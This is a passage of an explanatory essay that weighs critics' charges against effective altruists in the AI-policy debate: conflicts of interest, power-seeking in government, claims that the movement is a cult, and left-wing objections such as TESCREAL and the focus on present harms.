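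The other side has at least as much money at stake. Sacks has kept financial ties to a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI, and Huang's company sells AI chips. Leading the Future, the largest political group funded by the AI industry, gets its money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, who lost his race for Congress. Dismissing arguments about AI because of a financial interest would rule out nearly everyone in this dispute.

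We can also check the charge of exaggeration against effective altruists' past predictions. The Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times credits them with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would improve, and says that many recent incidents resemble frightening scenarios they described on blogs years ago. That is a better record than most of their critics have, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction, because it is easier to predict that AI will become powerful than what it will do once it is.

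### Do they want power?

Critics were accusing effective altruists of seeking power before the dispute began. In 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a former Defense Department official who said that Jason Matheny, the head of the policy institute RAND and a former member of the Biden administration, had set out to "infiltrate" government with people who shared his "doomsayer philosophy". The evidence was a 2017 speech in which Matheny told an effective altruism forum that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior positions could have incredible influence. RAND answered that he wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and thought a wide range of views essential.

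The speech is evidence that effective altruists have deliberately sought influence in government. Business groups, trade unions and churches do the same, and Matheny made his case openly. "Infiltrate" implies that people hid their aims, and nothing in the speech shows that. But a small movement with rich donors can gain far more influence than its numbers would justify, and voters are entitled to know when officials owe their jobs or training to it.

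Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, makes a more philosophical version of the charge. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that he compares AI safety with Marxism-Leninism. He argues that AI safety's vanguard claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future, much as communist vanguards claimed such knowledge of where history was inevitably going. In his view, both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrain everyone else for their own good.

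The comparison applies equally well to experts on earthquakes or nuclear reactors, who also restrict what other people may build because of probabilities that most of us can't check. In a democracy, legislators can overrule these experts. Sankar would have a strong case against effective altruists who wanted to bypass elected governments, but the ones he attacks mostly want those governments to pass laws. Effective altruists' estimates are much less reliable than an engineer's, so legislators have more reason to question them.

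Coxon supplied better evidence for this charge than any of Trump's allies did. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race, because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". The Economist raises the same worry in an editorial. Effective altruists fear an AI that pursues a single, fatally wrong objective, and the editorial warns that a small group of people could do the same. It adds that people who think they act for trillions of future humans may stop noticing their neighbours' rights and opinions.

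This is a serious criticism, and it applies most to effective altruists who help build the technology. A company that builds superintelligence first would gain a great deal of control over AI, while a researcher who only publishes warnings, even an arrogant one, gains none. Many effective altruists agree about the danger. Leaders at the February summit wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power than on any other area. But people who sincerely want to prevent others from taking over can still trust their own friends too much.

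### Is it a cult?

The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The memo's author accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, and linked it to abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. Singer says the memo revives his most controversial statements on unrelated ethical questions without explaining his reasons for them or showing that they influenced the movement.

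Most of this evidence is about strange beliefs, which aren't enough to make a cult. People usually use the word for groups that have a leader members must obey, press members to cut off outsiders and punish those who disagree or leave. Effective altruism has no leader to obey. Singer says he has never been a doomer and has often criticised some effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction from AI, yet the movement still treats him as one of its founding thinkers. He also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of humans and animals, and 35% leaned towards long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer says concern about AI has grown a lot since then, so those shares have probably shifted.

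Critics are partly right about what effective altruists believe. Some do work to help shrimp, and some think AI systems may one day deserve rights. But giving shrimp some moral weight doesn't mean preferring them to families. An effective altruist might fund a cheap reform that spares millions of shrimp some pain and still save a child before any number of them. Effective altruists give to poor countries because a dollar usually does more good there, not because they put foreigners before citizens, as critics charge. By the same reasoning, they would give to Americans if that saved more lives.

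Critics who call the movement insular have a better case. The Amodeis, Karnofsky and many AI safety researchers have long been friends, housemates, colleagues or relatives, and one critic of the February summit complained of an echo chamber. Dario and Daniela Amodei deny being effective altruists. Anthropic has been trying to distance itself from the movement, so readers may reasonably suspect that these denials are convenient. But if people this close to the movement can publicly reject the label and keep their friends, the movement doesn't work much like a cult.

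Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism partly blames the movement's own explanations. He told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that effective altruists could do better at explaining how they approach hard tradeoffs. Misinterpretation is a charitable explanation for an opposition research file, but it better fits the many people who first heard of effective altruism in September and learned about its work on shrimp before its work on bednets.

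### Criticism from the left

Some of the movement's harshest critics think AI companies already have too much power. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's team on the ethics of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who was once a longtermist, argue that effective altruists and AI's boosters share a utopian programme. In a 2024 paper they coined the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say that people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction both believe AGI will transform everything, and that both help make building it seem like the most important project in the world.

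Effective altruists' hopes fit this description quite well. Many want much the same future as the accelerationists, and longtermists fear extinction so much partly because they think that future could be so good. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, both the fear and the hope will look absurd.

But people can agree about how powerful AI will be and disagree about what to do. Two engineers may agree that a dam would power a whole country, while only one wants to fill it before anybody has inspected the wall. People can also fear AI without believing in paradise. Singer wants governments to control AI because it could do extremely serious harm even without causing extinction, and that argument doesn't depend on settling other galaxies.

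Gebru and Torres also object to AGI as an engineering goal. They argue that engineers can't test a system that is supposed to do everything, as they can one built for a specific job, so they want developers to build narrower tools. In practice this puts them close to MIRI, whose treaty would also allow specialised systems, though they would reject MIRI's reasons.

The New Republic is more concerned with wealth. It argues that effective altruism gives the rich a moral excuse, because they can describe any fortune as a step towards doing good, as Bankman-Fried did before his fraud came to light. It illustrates how the movement's reasoning can go wrong with an imagined programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. If bednets cost $2 to $5 each and 600 nets save one life, the same money could save as many as eight children a week, so a strict effective altruist might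 conclude that the programme is actively harmful. This estimate counts only the price of the nets. The movement's own figure is about $5,500 per life, so the money would save fewer than two children a week. That is still a powerful reason to buy nets, and the magazine is right that many people would find the conclusion hard to accept. But this criticism has little to do with doom, and it applies at least as much to effective altruists who never think about AI.

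Other critics on the left say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance or lost jobs. Politicians have limited time, and a warning that everyone may die can make an unfair benefits decision seem trivial. The events of September give this argument mixed support. After Coxon's post, Democrats in Congress demanded new regulation, so the alarm didn't make them less willing to act. But laws such as the RAISE Act mainly concern the safety of the most advanced models, and a company could comply with them while its software unfairly rejected job applicants.

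The two sets of concerns sometimes lead to the same policy. In February Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Someone worried about civil liberties today could support that refusal as easily as someone worried about AI takeover. Singer suggests the refusal may be one reason the administration later targeted Anthropic.
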